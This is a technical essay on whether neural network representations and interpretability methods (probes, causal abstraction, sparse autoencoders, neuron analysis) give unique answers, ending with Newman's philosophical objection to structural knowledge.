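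Since both runs have the same output, the map T = ĝ⁻¹∘g converts one representation into the other. It changes distances by a factor of at most (1 + L)². By a theorem from geometry, a map that nearly preserves all distances is close to one that preserves them exactly, which can only rotate, reflect and shift. The proof also requires g to be smooth and invertible, and the representations to fill a convex region.

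The bound is too loose to use as a guarantee. In three dimensions c is about 18.8, so even if g changes distances by at most 1%, ε is 2.7Δ, more than the width of the representation. To bring ε down to a tenth of Δ, L would have to be about 0.000014. But the theorem also predicts that networks agree more when g distorts distances less, and Nelson and colleagues confirmed this with pairs of small autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it. As they varied the activation function from ReLU to linear, the pairs matched better but reconstructed the images less accurately.

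The assumption that every optimal run has the same output is reasonable for masked autoencoders, which reconstruct an image from a partly hidden copy. Their squared-error loss has a single best output, the average of all images consistent with the visible part. The argument for language models has a gap. Nelson and colleagues treat the last layer as the output, but Roeder and colleagues' theorem fixes that layer only up to a linear map, which can stretch some directions and shrink others. So at best, the proof supports agreement between earlier layers up to a linear map, not up to a rotation.

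Nelson and colleagues also measured how closely pairs of pretrained models match. The table gives the average distance between the two models' representations of the same input, as a share of Δ, after the best transformation of each kind.

| Pair of models | Reordering and sign flips | Rotation and rescaling | Any linear map | ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M language models | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
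| Masked autoencoders, pair 1 | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.145 |
| Masked autoencoders, pair 2 | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 0.175 |
| ResNet-18 image classifiers | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 0.312 |

Nelson and colleagues call the linear match between the language models excellent, which seems generous. A linear map removed 40% of the error that remained after reordering, compared with about 80% for the masked autoencoders. For the autoencoders, the theory predicts that a rotation will be nearly enough, but a general linear map left less than half as much error as a rotation did. Part of that advantage may come from fitting and scoring the maps on the same data, which favors the general linear map because it has the most free parameters.

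### Removing the rotation and finding the true variables

For the ICA column, Nelson and colleagues applied linear ICA to each model separately, then matched the resulting coordinates by reordering them and flipping signs, rather than fitting a map between the two models. They prove that if a linear map nearly aligns two representations, then after ICA the representations nearly match except for the order and signs of their coordinates. The representation need not consist of independent sources, but its least Gaussian axes must stand out clearly from the alternatives, which rules out a Gaussian representation like LeJEPA's. In the table, ICA achieved between 25% and 59% of the improvement that the best rotation gave over reordering alone.

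Axes can be reproducible without corresponding to the true latent variables. To prove that they correspond, Nelson and colleagues need three more assumptions: the variables are independent and non-Gaussian, the true mixing function nearly preserves distances, and the autoencoder reconstructs its inputs perfectly. The inverse of the true mixing function can then replace the second encoder in the proof.

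Nelson and colleagues illustrate a distance-preserving mixing function with a white square that slides across a black frame. A small step changes the same number of pixels wherever the square is. If the square's size also varies, larger squares change more pixels per step. With a fourfold range of sizes, their formula allows distances to change by a factor of 2, and the error bound is then more than four times the width of the latent space.

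In practice the recipe did better than the bound suggests. Modularity measures how far each coordinate encodes only one factor. On four image collections with known factors, plain autoencoders followed by ICA had an average modularity of 0.65, compared with 0.39 without ICA and 0.59 for β-VAE, the best of the specialised methods. But β-TCVAE was better than the recipe at keeping each factor in few coordinates, and it also had higher modularity on the one collection of real photographs (0.51 against 0.44). Nelson and colleagues used the true factors to choose the training settings, so the scores show what is possible with labels. The scores don't solve the problem, identified by Locatello and colleagues, of choosing a model without labels.

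Nelson and colleagues ran a test on cell microscopy images, where the true latent variables are unknown. Biologists alter a gene in some cells and photograph the cells to see whether the change had an effect, but images also vary for technical reasons, such as differences between experiments. The researchers took representations from OpenPhenom, a large masked autoencoder for cell images, trained classifiers on them to distinguish altered cells from controls, and tested the classifiers on new plates. The score is the chance that a classifier ranks an altered example above a control, so guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over six genes, the score was 0.69 for the original representation, 0.72 after rescaling to uncorrelated coordinates, 0.70 after the same rescaling followed by a random rotation, and 0.73 after independent component analysis (ICA).

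The random rotation is a useful control because it keeps all the information and changes only the axes. The classifiers were decision trees, which split on one coordinate at a time and so benefit from well-chosen axes. The gain suggests that ICA partly separated biological from technical variation, but it doesn't show that the coordinates are the true causes of either. The theorem also requires perfect reconstruction of the hidden parts of an image, which a masked autoencoder can't achieve.

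### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The theorems compare networks with the same data and objective. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) claim more broadly that representations are converging across networks with different architectures, data and even types of input. As image models and language models grow, they become more alike in which items they represent as similar, where a picture and its caption count as the same item. Huh and colleagues suggest that the networks are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, and compare this model to Plato's ideal reality.

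The strength of the evidence depends on the measure of similarity. Neighbour overlap is the share of an item's nearest neighbours that two models have in common. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the similarities between all pairs of items. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues, 2026) argues that model size and combining scores across layers can both inflate such measures. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items to measure the scores that arise by chance, and corrected for them. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), the correction largely removed the upward trend with model size for CKA and other global measures, but not for neighbour overlap. Larger models had more neighbours in common, but the distances between items did not match more closely.

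Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the trend in CKA can disappear because of how the correction treats the maximum over layers, so global convergence remains an open question. Neighbour overlap is in any case a weak form of agreement. When data are dense, a map that preserves angles locally also preserves each point's nearest neighbours, even if it badly distorts larger distances. Two representations can therefore share neighbours even when no linear map connects them.

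*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between randomly initialised language models and 0.612 between trained ones. Architecture alone can therefore produce high similarity, and in this comparison training made the models less alike.

In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues found stronger evidence for a shared global structure by translating one text-embedding model's vectors into another's without using any text that both models had encoded. Such a method has to match the overall shapes of the two clouds of vectors, so it can work only if the shapes are similar and irregular. If both clouds were round and Gaussian, every rotation would fit equally well. But text-embedding models learn from similar material, so this result is weaker evidence that models trained on different kinds of data share a structure.

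### A test on world models

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, looked for convergence in networks that predict the effects of actions. They kept several pretrained image encoders fixed and, for each one, trained a six-layer transformer to predict the encoder's features for the next frame in five simulated tasks. They then compared the transformers' internal states with those of a reference model that planned well.

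Neighbour overlap with the reference generally rose during the first ten passes through the data when the encoder was a transformer, but stayed low when it was ResNet, a convolutional encoder. Overlap usually fell between the encoders' features and the transformers' early states, and often rose again with training, so the similarity did not come only from the encoders. Overlap did not increase steadily with longer training, so the results don't show models converging on a single end point.

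Li, Ma and colleagues also joined the first three layers of one transformer to the last three of another, training only small networks to connect them. On a maze task, the combined models reached the goal in 72% to 90% of trials. On a harder task with a wall, combinations of the models built on the encoders DINOv2 and SigLIP succeeded in 62% or 64% of trials, depending on which model supplied the first three layers, compared with 90% and 86% for the intact models. When the first three layers came from a model built on a masked autoencoder, the success rate fell to 2% or zero.

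Li, Ma and colleagues attribute that failure mainly to the masked-autoencoder model being a weaker planner. But the intact model succeeded in 56% of trials, so its early layers held enough information for its own later layers to use. The connecting networks failed to translate that information for another model. Where they succeeded, they showed that one model's later layers can use information from another's early layers. Because the connecting networks could apply nonlinear maps, their success doesn't show that the two representations are related by a linear map.

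### Agreement without accuracy

Two networks' representations can agree because they share a distortion. This is likely when the networks are trained on the same data for the same task.

Suppose the commentator on the robot arm now says only "bent" or "straight", and the log odds of "bent" are z³, where z is the elbow angle measured from some threshold. Every network that has one number in its last layer and predicts the commentator perfectly then represents a multiple of z³. These networks agree up to a linear map, but equal movements of the elbow change each representation by unequal amounts. The curve comes from how the commentator chooses words, so a commentator who chose differently would give a different curve. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) makes the general point that Roeder and colleagues relate learned representations to each other and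 not to the true latent variables. It tries to relate them to the true variables by adding assumptions about how the data arise.

Without such assumptions, it is unclear what networks converge towards. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) considers the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on its target. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that unless something determines what a representation is about, alignment may reflect spurious correlations. How the network uses a representation might determine what it is about. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg examine this use by changing activations and observing the output.

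Even if two networks learn the same representation, showing that it matches human concepts takes separate evidence. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they may share human categories whether or not those categories describe the world well. A network trained on camera images and motor commands doesn't learn from human text. Two such networks could agree perfectly on a pair of coordinates that each mix the shoulder with the elbow, even though engineers have no word for either coordinate. The theory of natural latents is an attempt to establish when different agents' concepts must correspond, but a high similarity score between two networks does not show that the theory's conditions hold.

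## Whether methods for reading a network give a unique answer

People disagree about what a trained network represents partly because "represents" can mean either that a variable is decodable from the network or that the network uses it. In a network that controls an arm, for example, the elbow angle is decodable if some readout recovers it from the activations. The network uses the angle if editing the activations to encode a different angle changes the motor commands as a real change of angle would.

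Decodability is easy to achieve. In Tan and colleagues' robot recordings, a linear probe could read the current force from an untrained network, because random layers can preserve much of their input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects similar cases, in which probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal analyses have produced plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks. The title refers to a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number.

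### Black and white, mine and theirs

Othello is a board game in which two players place black and white discs and flip each other's. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer solely to predict the next move, using move lists from millions of randomly generated games. The network never saw a board, but nearly all its predictions were legal moves.

The researchers trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. Linear probes got about a fifth of the squares wrong. Probes with one hidden layer got under 2% wrong, compared with about a quarter on an untrained network. The researchers then edited the activations until the probe classified one disc as the other colour, and the network's predicted moves changed to match the altered board. The network therefore used the board information, which seemed to be stored nonlinearly.

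In 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg showed that linear probes could read the board almost perfectly if each disc was labeled "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) or "theirs" (belonging to the opponent) instead of black or white.

The difference arises because a disc's colour is the product of two variables. Let m be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let p be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The colour, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then c = mp. If m and p are independent and each takes its two values equally often, c is uncorrelated with both. A linear readout of m and p that calls a disc black above some threshold can be right for at most three of the four combinations. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product and get all four right.

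The pairs (m, p) and (c, p) contain the same information and are related by the same two-bit recoding that Zhang and colleagues used to show that the simplest representation depends on the tasks. Requiring a linear readout favours m. The network plausibly stores m too, because the rules of Othello are the same for both players, and a network that stores "mine" and "theirs" needs only one version of them.

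Editing one disc doesn't show which pair the network computes with, because changing m while p stays fixed also changes c. A better test would edit p alone. The predictions should stay the same if the network computes legal moves from m, but change if it computes them from c and p, because the edit would then turn the current player's discs into the opponent's.

### Searching for truth by consistency

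Probes need labels, and nobody has reliable labels for some quantities, such as what a language model believes. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed finding a model's beliefs without labels. Their method takes a yes-or-no question and makes two versions, one answered "yes" and the other "no". A probe reads the model's activations on each version and gives the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that the answer is correct. Training minimises

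(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²,

averaged over many questions. The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to one. The second stops the probe from satisfying that requirement by always answering 0.5.

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved in 2023 that this objective does not single out truth. For any yes-or-no property of questions, such as whether the question contains the word "banana", we can set p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions with the property and do the reverse for the others. Both terms are then zero for every question, which is the lowest possible loss. With 100 questions there are 2¹⁰⁰ such assignments, all with the same loss.

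Imperfect probes have the same problem. Exchanging p⁺ and p⁻ on any set of questions reverses the probe's answers to those questions without changing the loss.

The proof allows the probe to be any function, but in practice probes are usually linear in the activations. A linear probe can only pick out properties that the activations encode linearly, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. When they added "Banana" to the end of some film reviews and "Shed" to the end of others, the method often learned to detect the added word instead of whether the review was favourable. When a prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the method often detected her opinion.

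The first result is surprising because the added word is the same in both versions of a question. To satisfy the objective, a probe must output "true" for the "yes" version when the word is "Banana" and for the "no" version when it is "Shed". This output is a product of two features, like the colour of an Othello disc, so the network's activations must have contained a direction for that product.

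Adding more rules of logic might exclude the random words, but it would not exclude Alice, because any coherent set of beliefs satisfies the rules, whether it belongs to the model, a fictional character or the person who wrote the prompt.

### Swapping activations between inputs

Causal abstraction is an attempt to test whether a network computes something in the same way as a proposed algorithm. Atticus Geiger and colleagues used a task with four items, x₁ to x₄. The answer is "true" if the two pairs are alike, meaning that both contain equal items or both contain unequal ones. One algorithm computes L, whether x₁ equals x₂, and R, whether x₃ equals x₄, and then checks whether L equals R. To test whether a network has its own version of L, an experimenter carries out an interchange intervention:

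1. Choose a layer and an alignment map φ, an invertible function that converts the layer's activations into new coordinates. Assign some of these coordinates to L.
2. Run the network on a base input such as (A, A, B, C). Here L is true and R is false, so the answer is "false".
3. Run it on a source input such as (D, E, F, F), where L is false, and record the coordinates assigned to L.
4. Run the base input again, but replace L's coordinates with the recorded ones. Convert back to activations with φ⁻¹ and let the network finish.
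5. Make the same replacement in the algorithm. L is now false, as is R, so the answer becomes "true". Check whether the network agrees.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. If φ leaves the activations unchanged, the test assumes that each variable has its own neurons. Geiger and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search, lets φ be any rotation or reflection and trains it to maximize the accuracy. A variable can then be spread over many neurons, but it must still occupy a linear subspace.

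Unlike a probe, this procedure tests whether the network uses a variable. It was supposed to solve the problem of overly powerful readouts, because a readout that computes L itself would not normally let an experimenter control the network's answers.

### When the alignment map can be any function

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that a sufficiently powerful φ does give such control. Under five assumptions, some φ gives a perfect score for any algorithm that solves the same task as the network:

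- There are countably many possible inputs, as with text.
- Different inputs give different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps into its layers in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

No two inputs produce the same activations, so φ can work as a lookup table that gives the value of L for each input. A swap then creates a combination of coordinates that no ordinary input produces. We can choose where φ⁻¹ sends this combination, so we pick unused activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer. The network passes the test because we used its outputs to build φ.

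Sutter and colleagues then trained alignment maps, using invertible neural networks for the nonlinear ones. On the pairs task, with a small three-layer network, linear maps scored much lower in the third layer than in earlier ones, which would normally suggest that the third layer no longer encodes L and R. The drop disappeared with nonlinear maps. A nonlinear map also scored over 80% on an untrained network.

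They also tested language models on sentences such as "Ana and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a book to", where the next word should be "Ana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, the order in which the names recur. Of the Pythia models they studied, only those with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. But with an eight-layer φ, the algorithm perfectly matched the untrained models of every size. The theorem does not cover this result, because it assumes that the network can solve the task.

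An untrained transformer retains enough information about the names and their order for a powerful map to compute the answer and arrange the activations to produce it. The experimenter then credits the network with a computation that the map performs. For the 410-million-parameter model, simpler maps became sufficient as training progressed, and a linear map scored nearly perfectly only once training was complete.

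That pattern makes linear maps look more trustworthy. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. Their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so even linear maps may have done part of the task. Requiring φ to be linear also assumes that the network stores variables linearly, so the test can't be used to find out whether it does.

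Testing φ on new material gives some protection against memorization. The learned maps scored poorly when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training. The lookup table in the proof would also fail, since it has no entries for unfamiliar inputs. A researcher who reports a nonlinear map should therefore show that it works on new names and that the same kind of map fails on an untrained network. Even if the map passes both checks, a different algorithm might pass them too.

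### Many explanations of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough for them to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They searched for explanations in two ways.

One method starts from the network and lists its circuits, the subsets of neurons and connections that link inputs to outputs. When tested on XOR, it found many different circuits that computed the function perfectly without the rest of the network. The neurons in any one circuit could also be interpreted as logic gates in several ways that agreed with the activations.

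Starting from the algorithm, they took only two candidates and searched for groups of neurons that passed the interchange test. For each candidate, more than one group passed with a perfect score.

An even smaller network can have multiple interpretations. Its inputs a and b are each 0 or 1, and its two hidden neurons compute h₁ = ReLU(a + b) and h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1). The output is h₁ − 2h₂, which counts as true if it exceeds 0.5.

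| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One 0 and one 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Two accounts of the network match every row. In the first, a positive h₁ means "at least one input is true", h₂ means "both are true", and the network outputs "at least one but not both". In the second, h₁ means "exactly one is true" when it equals 1, so the first neuron alone completes the task and the second is irrelevant.

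An interchange intervention distinguishes the two accounts. If we copy h₁ = 2 from the last row into the middle row, the output becomes 2, which counts as true. Only the first account predicts this. The causal test is therefore stricter than agreement with the activations, but Méloux and colleagues' results show that several algorithms can still pass it.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to large networks. XOR has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. A richer task would allow many more tests, but a larger network also contains vastly more candidate circuits, too many to list.

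Méloux and colleagues distinguish these conflicts from harmless differences between explanations. A biologist and a physicist can explain the same animal differently because they ask different questions. The conflicting explanations of a network answer the same question and meet the same standard of proof, yet they disagree about which neurons do what. One response is to give up on uniqueness and accept any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour or lets us control it. That may be enough for steering a model in familiar situations, but it is riskier when the explanation has to cover new ones, because two explanations that agree on every tested input can disagree on others.

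### Sparse autoencoders

The methods so far require the researcher to propose a variable. A sparse autoencoder proposes its own. It assumes that each activation vector is a sum of a few directions, called features, from a much larger dictionary. An encoder turns the activation vector a into a code s with thousands of entries, most of them zero. A decoder reconstructs the vector as Ds, where each column of the matrix D is the direction of one feature. The classic training objective is

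‖a − Ds‖² + λ Σ|sⱼ|,

where the columns of D have length one and λ sets the price of using features. A newer version, TopK, drops the price and keeps only the k largest entries of s.

Suppose the dictionary D is known, and two codes s and s′, each using at most k features, give the same activation vector a, so Ds = Ds′ = a. Then D(s − s′) = 0, and s − s′ has at most 2k nonzero entries. If every set of 2k columns of D is linearly independent, s must equal s′. So a sufficiently sparse code is unique even if the dictionary has far more features than the activation vector has entries.

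The dictionary itself is harder to determine. Michal Aharon, Michael Elad and Alfred Bruckstein proved in 2006 that sparse data can determine it up to the order, sign and scale of its features. Their proof requires at least k + 1 examples of every combination of k features, along with conditions that rule out coincidences. A dictionary of 32,768 features with 32 active at a time has about 10¹⁰⁹ such combinations. No language model's activations come close to providing that many examples, though fewer may be enough in practice.

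Real features also don't appear in every combination. Suppose a language model has a unit direction u for "starts with L" and a perpendicular unit direction v for "lion". The word "lion" always activates both, giving u + v, while other L-words in this example give u alone. With the true dictionary, u and v, the sparsity penalty (the sum of the absolute coefficients) for "lion" is 1 + 1 = 2. With the columns u and (u + v)/√2, it is √2, or about 1.41, and the penalty for the other words is unchanged. With unit-length columns, the penalty can't be less than the length of the reconstructed vector, so no dictionary has a lower penalty on these words than the second one.

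Every perfect training run would therefore find the second dictionary, in which the feature for L-words does not respond to "lion". The result would be statistically identifiable in Nelson and colleagues' sense, but not structurally identifiable. In 2024, David Chanin and colleagues found this kind of error in real sparse autoencoders and called it feature absorption.

### Different seeds, different features

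In practice, separate training runs don't produce the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed that sets the autoencoder's initial weights, keeping the language model, the data and the order of the data fixed. They paired the features of two runs to maximize their average similarity. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions were both matched to the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

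Autoencoders with 32,768 features, trained on one layer of Pythia-160M with different random seeds, shared 42% of their features. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of one run's features appeared in none of the other eight.

Some unshared features are interpretable, so any single run misses some interpretable features. An automated method wrote a description of each feature and tested how well the description predicted when the feature was active. Shared features scored higher on average, but some unshared ones also scored well. One unshared feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in the other run responded to fragments of words.

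Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the many local optima of the training objective. If they are right, their result does not contradict the uniqueness theorems, which concern optimal solutions. Longer training did increase the overlap, but larger dictionaries and more active features reduced it, and researchers have scaled these tools in that direction.

How many features two runs share also depends on the training method. Autoencoders trained with the classic sparsity penalty shared more features across runs than TopK autoencoders did. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries and the classic penalty, found that over 90% of features were shared. Xiangchen Song and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should make consistency a goal, and they reached an average similarity of 0.80 between TopK runs by choosing the training settings carefully. That average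 is not directly comparable with the percentages above, because it can still include many features without a good match. Thomas Fel and colleagues made dictionaries for image models more stable by building each feature from data points.

Stability obtained this way comes partly from the added constraint. An arbitrary rule that always chose the same dictionary would also be perfectly stable, so the constraint needs its own justification. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that similar behaviour does not ensure that two runs have the same features.

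Sparse coding also assumes that the right features form a dictionary. Lucius Bushnaq argues that the features a model uses in its computations need not form a basis or dictionary for its activations. If he is right, even a perfectly reproducible sparse code could describe the activations without describing the computation.

### Why neurons might be special

Neurons are already part of the network, so finding them requires no additional training. Whether they are better units of analysis than any other set of directions depends on the activation function.

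In a purely linear layer, the choice of neurons as axes is arbitrary, because the next layer's weights can undo any rotation. An elementwise activation function, which acts on each neuron separately, breaks this rotational symmetry. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

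For ReLU, the only invertible linear maps that can pass through the function in this way are reorderings combined with positive rescalings. Many recent language models use gated neurons, which multiply two quantities computed from the same input. The sign of a gated neuron is arbitrary too, because flipping the sign of one quantity and of the neuron's outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. The remaining ambiguity is close to the smallest group on the ladder, the signed permutations.

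This makes the neurons a preferred basis for the network's computation, but a neuron could still respond to several unrelated concepts, and for years most researchers thought this was typical. Anthropic (2023) concluded that neurons were not natural units for human understanding, and cited a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Sparse autoencoders were meant to separate these directions.

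### The return to neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this evidence had been misread. Cammarata had helped produce some of it. The essay attributes the confusing late layers of InceptionV1 to flaws in the architecture and to weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in the model's size or training data, 99% to 100% of neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

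For language models, Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations as two "poles". In preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata explains many apparent mixtures as growth from one concept to its neighbours. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" went on to detect "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters.

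That example also shows how much the count depends on judgement. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might count two jobs, one for spelling and one for a phrase. Cammarata treats the percentages as a rough guide, acknowledging that they depend on what counts as one thing and on how far one looks into weak activations. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of press reports, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings.

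Predictions test a description better than counts of jobs do, because a vague description should predict badly. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given only a description, a judge model distinguished passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. After switching a neuron off, the researchers replaced its strong activations with simulated ones based on the description, which undid 73% of the repairable damage.

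Comparison with random text is an easy test. Text that activates a shipwreck neuron and text that activates a steamship neuron would both stand out from random text, so either description might pass for either neuron. The simulation is a harder test, but two different descriptions could still score equally well on it. Using neurons determines which units to describe, but not whether each has one correct description.

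The same problem arises in choosing whether to interpret a neuron by what activates it or by what it contributes to the model's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, examine both. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" in two unrelated contexts, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron mixes computer security with the Bible if judged by its inputs, but has a single function if judged by its output. An automated description of when the neuron activates did not mention "John".

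They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is strong evidence against the idea that neurons constantly emit arbitrary mixtures. But the figure concerns single occasions, so it doesn't show whether a neuron serves unrelated purposes in different contexts. It therefore doesn't contradict the view in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), also from Anthropic, that each neuron contributes to several features depending on the context.

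### How many neurons a reader must follow

An explanation that mentions every neuron is useless, even if each neuron has a clear meaning. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that explanations based on neurons are as sparse as those based on sparse autoencoders. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised parts ("experts") of their model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%.

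That figure comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 models with the same 2.9% limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons in total. The number needed rose with model size in all four families of models without separate experts.

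Individual neurons can still be easy to interpret, but these results show that the full explanation of a prediction gets longer as models grow. A researcher who summarises 286,000 neurons has to choose which to group together, and that choice brings back some of the ambiguity that using neurons was supposed to remove. According to *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), the text on which one observes a neuron also matters.

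For some purposes the choice of description hardly matters. A detector, for example, can be judged by its errors, whatever its neurons are taken to mean. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search in most cases, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The selected neurons also steered the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

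### Between the neurons

Neurons are a preferred basis only where the activation function acts on them. In a transformer, each layer adds its results to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers read. No elementwise activation function acts directly on this stream, so its coordinates are much closer to arbitrary. The Othello probes read the board from the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that superposition is also likely there, because the residual stream needs compression more than the MLP neurons do and superposition everywhere would cause too much interference.

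Each neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream, so neurons supply a vocabulary for describing it. Shone and Dunlap found that these vectors keep roughly the same meaning across most layers. However, Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons and only 4,096 numbers in its residual stream, so many different combinations of neurons add up to the same total. We can record which neurons were active, and in that sense their contribution has a unique breakdown. But the later layers receive only the total, so they respond identically to every combination that produces it.

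## Reading a world model in human terms

Even if every successful training run gave a robot arm's controller the same internal state, and every reading method found it, an engineer checking whether the elbow was bent would still have to work out which part of that state represented the elbow. A model's structure is the pattern of relations among its states, and that pattern does not include labels for them.

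### Newman's objection

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that we know the qualities of our own perceptions but only the structure of the world behind them. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, replied that knowing only the world's structure would amount to knowing almost nothing about it.

Two systems have the same structure if we can match their members one to one so that related members of one correspond to related members of the other. Newman's example is a group of people, some of whom know each other. If we draw a dot for each person and a line for each acquaintance, the drawing has the same structure as the group. Newman's argument has four steps:

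1. All we know about the unperceived world is its structure.
2. Such knowledge has the form "some relation R among the world's objects has structure W", and we know nothing else about R.
3. A relation, as Russell defined it, is any set of pairs (or longer lists) of objects, whether or not the pairs have anything else in common.
4. Given the right number of objects, we can always choose pairs that have structure W.

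We can therefore learn only the number of objects from the statement in step 2. For example, suppose W is a ring of four members, each related to its two neighbours. Any four objects make six pairs, so there are 64 ways to choose which pairs are related. Three of these form a ring, and four form a star, in which one object is related to the other three. Four teacups therefore have the structure of both a ring and a star, depending on which pairs we choose.

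Demopoulos and Friedman's *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter* reprints the letter in which Russell conceded that his claim was "either false or trivial". Russell explained that he had always assumed some contact in space and time between the events we perceive and those we don't.

Newman considered two ways to fix this by excluding arbitrary lists of pairs, and rejected both. The first is to count only "real" relations, whose pairs share something besides being on the list. But if we name the four objects a, α, β and γ, the relation "has a name from a different alphabet" is real in this sense and forms a star. We can choose names that produce a real relation with any other structure in the same way. The second is to count only "important" relations, but if all we know about two relations is which objects they connect, we have no grounds for calling one more important. Newman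 concluded that we must know at least one relation directly, such as two events being next to each other in space and time.

Demopoulos and Friedman show that adding observations to the structure helps less than one might expect. The Ramsey sentence of a scientific theory keeps the theory's terms for observable things but replaces each theoretical term with "some property" or "some relation". It is true whenever the theory is consistent, its observable predictions are correct and the world contains enough objects. Similarly, if we say only that a network has some internal states, related somehow, that account for its predictions, we add little to saying that it predicts well.

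Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, points out that structural knowledge can also mean something stronger. We may know the structure of the relations between objects and lack only the objects' identities, which is far from trivial. Identifiability theorems make claims of this stronger kind. For example, the chaser on the ring has five memory states, which allow 5⁵ = 3,125 possible transition tables, and only 24 of these run through all five states in a single cycle. An engineer who finds such a cycle in the chaser's own transitions has learned something, because the relation comes from the mechanism and not from the engineer's choice.

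### Relations that do causal work

Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi defended structuralism in 2006 by requiring its relations to be natural or causally significant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism*, Demopoulos replies that a theory can make significant claims about relations that are not natural, and that its meaning doesn't depend on a commitment to natural relations. Melia and Saatsi preferred to add phrases such as "it is physically necessary that" to the theory instead of restricting which properties count. *Melia and Saatsi on structural realism* (Yudell 2010) argues that their solution needs the restriction anyway, so structuralists may be unable to do without natural properties.

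Defining naturalness for the whole universe is hard, but causal significance is easier to establish in a neural network, because an experimenter can change an activation and observe the effect. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that correspondences between a network's states and the world are easy to find, and that a correspondence supports a claim about representation only if the system exploits it, so that its success at some task depends on how good the correspondence is.

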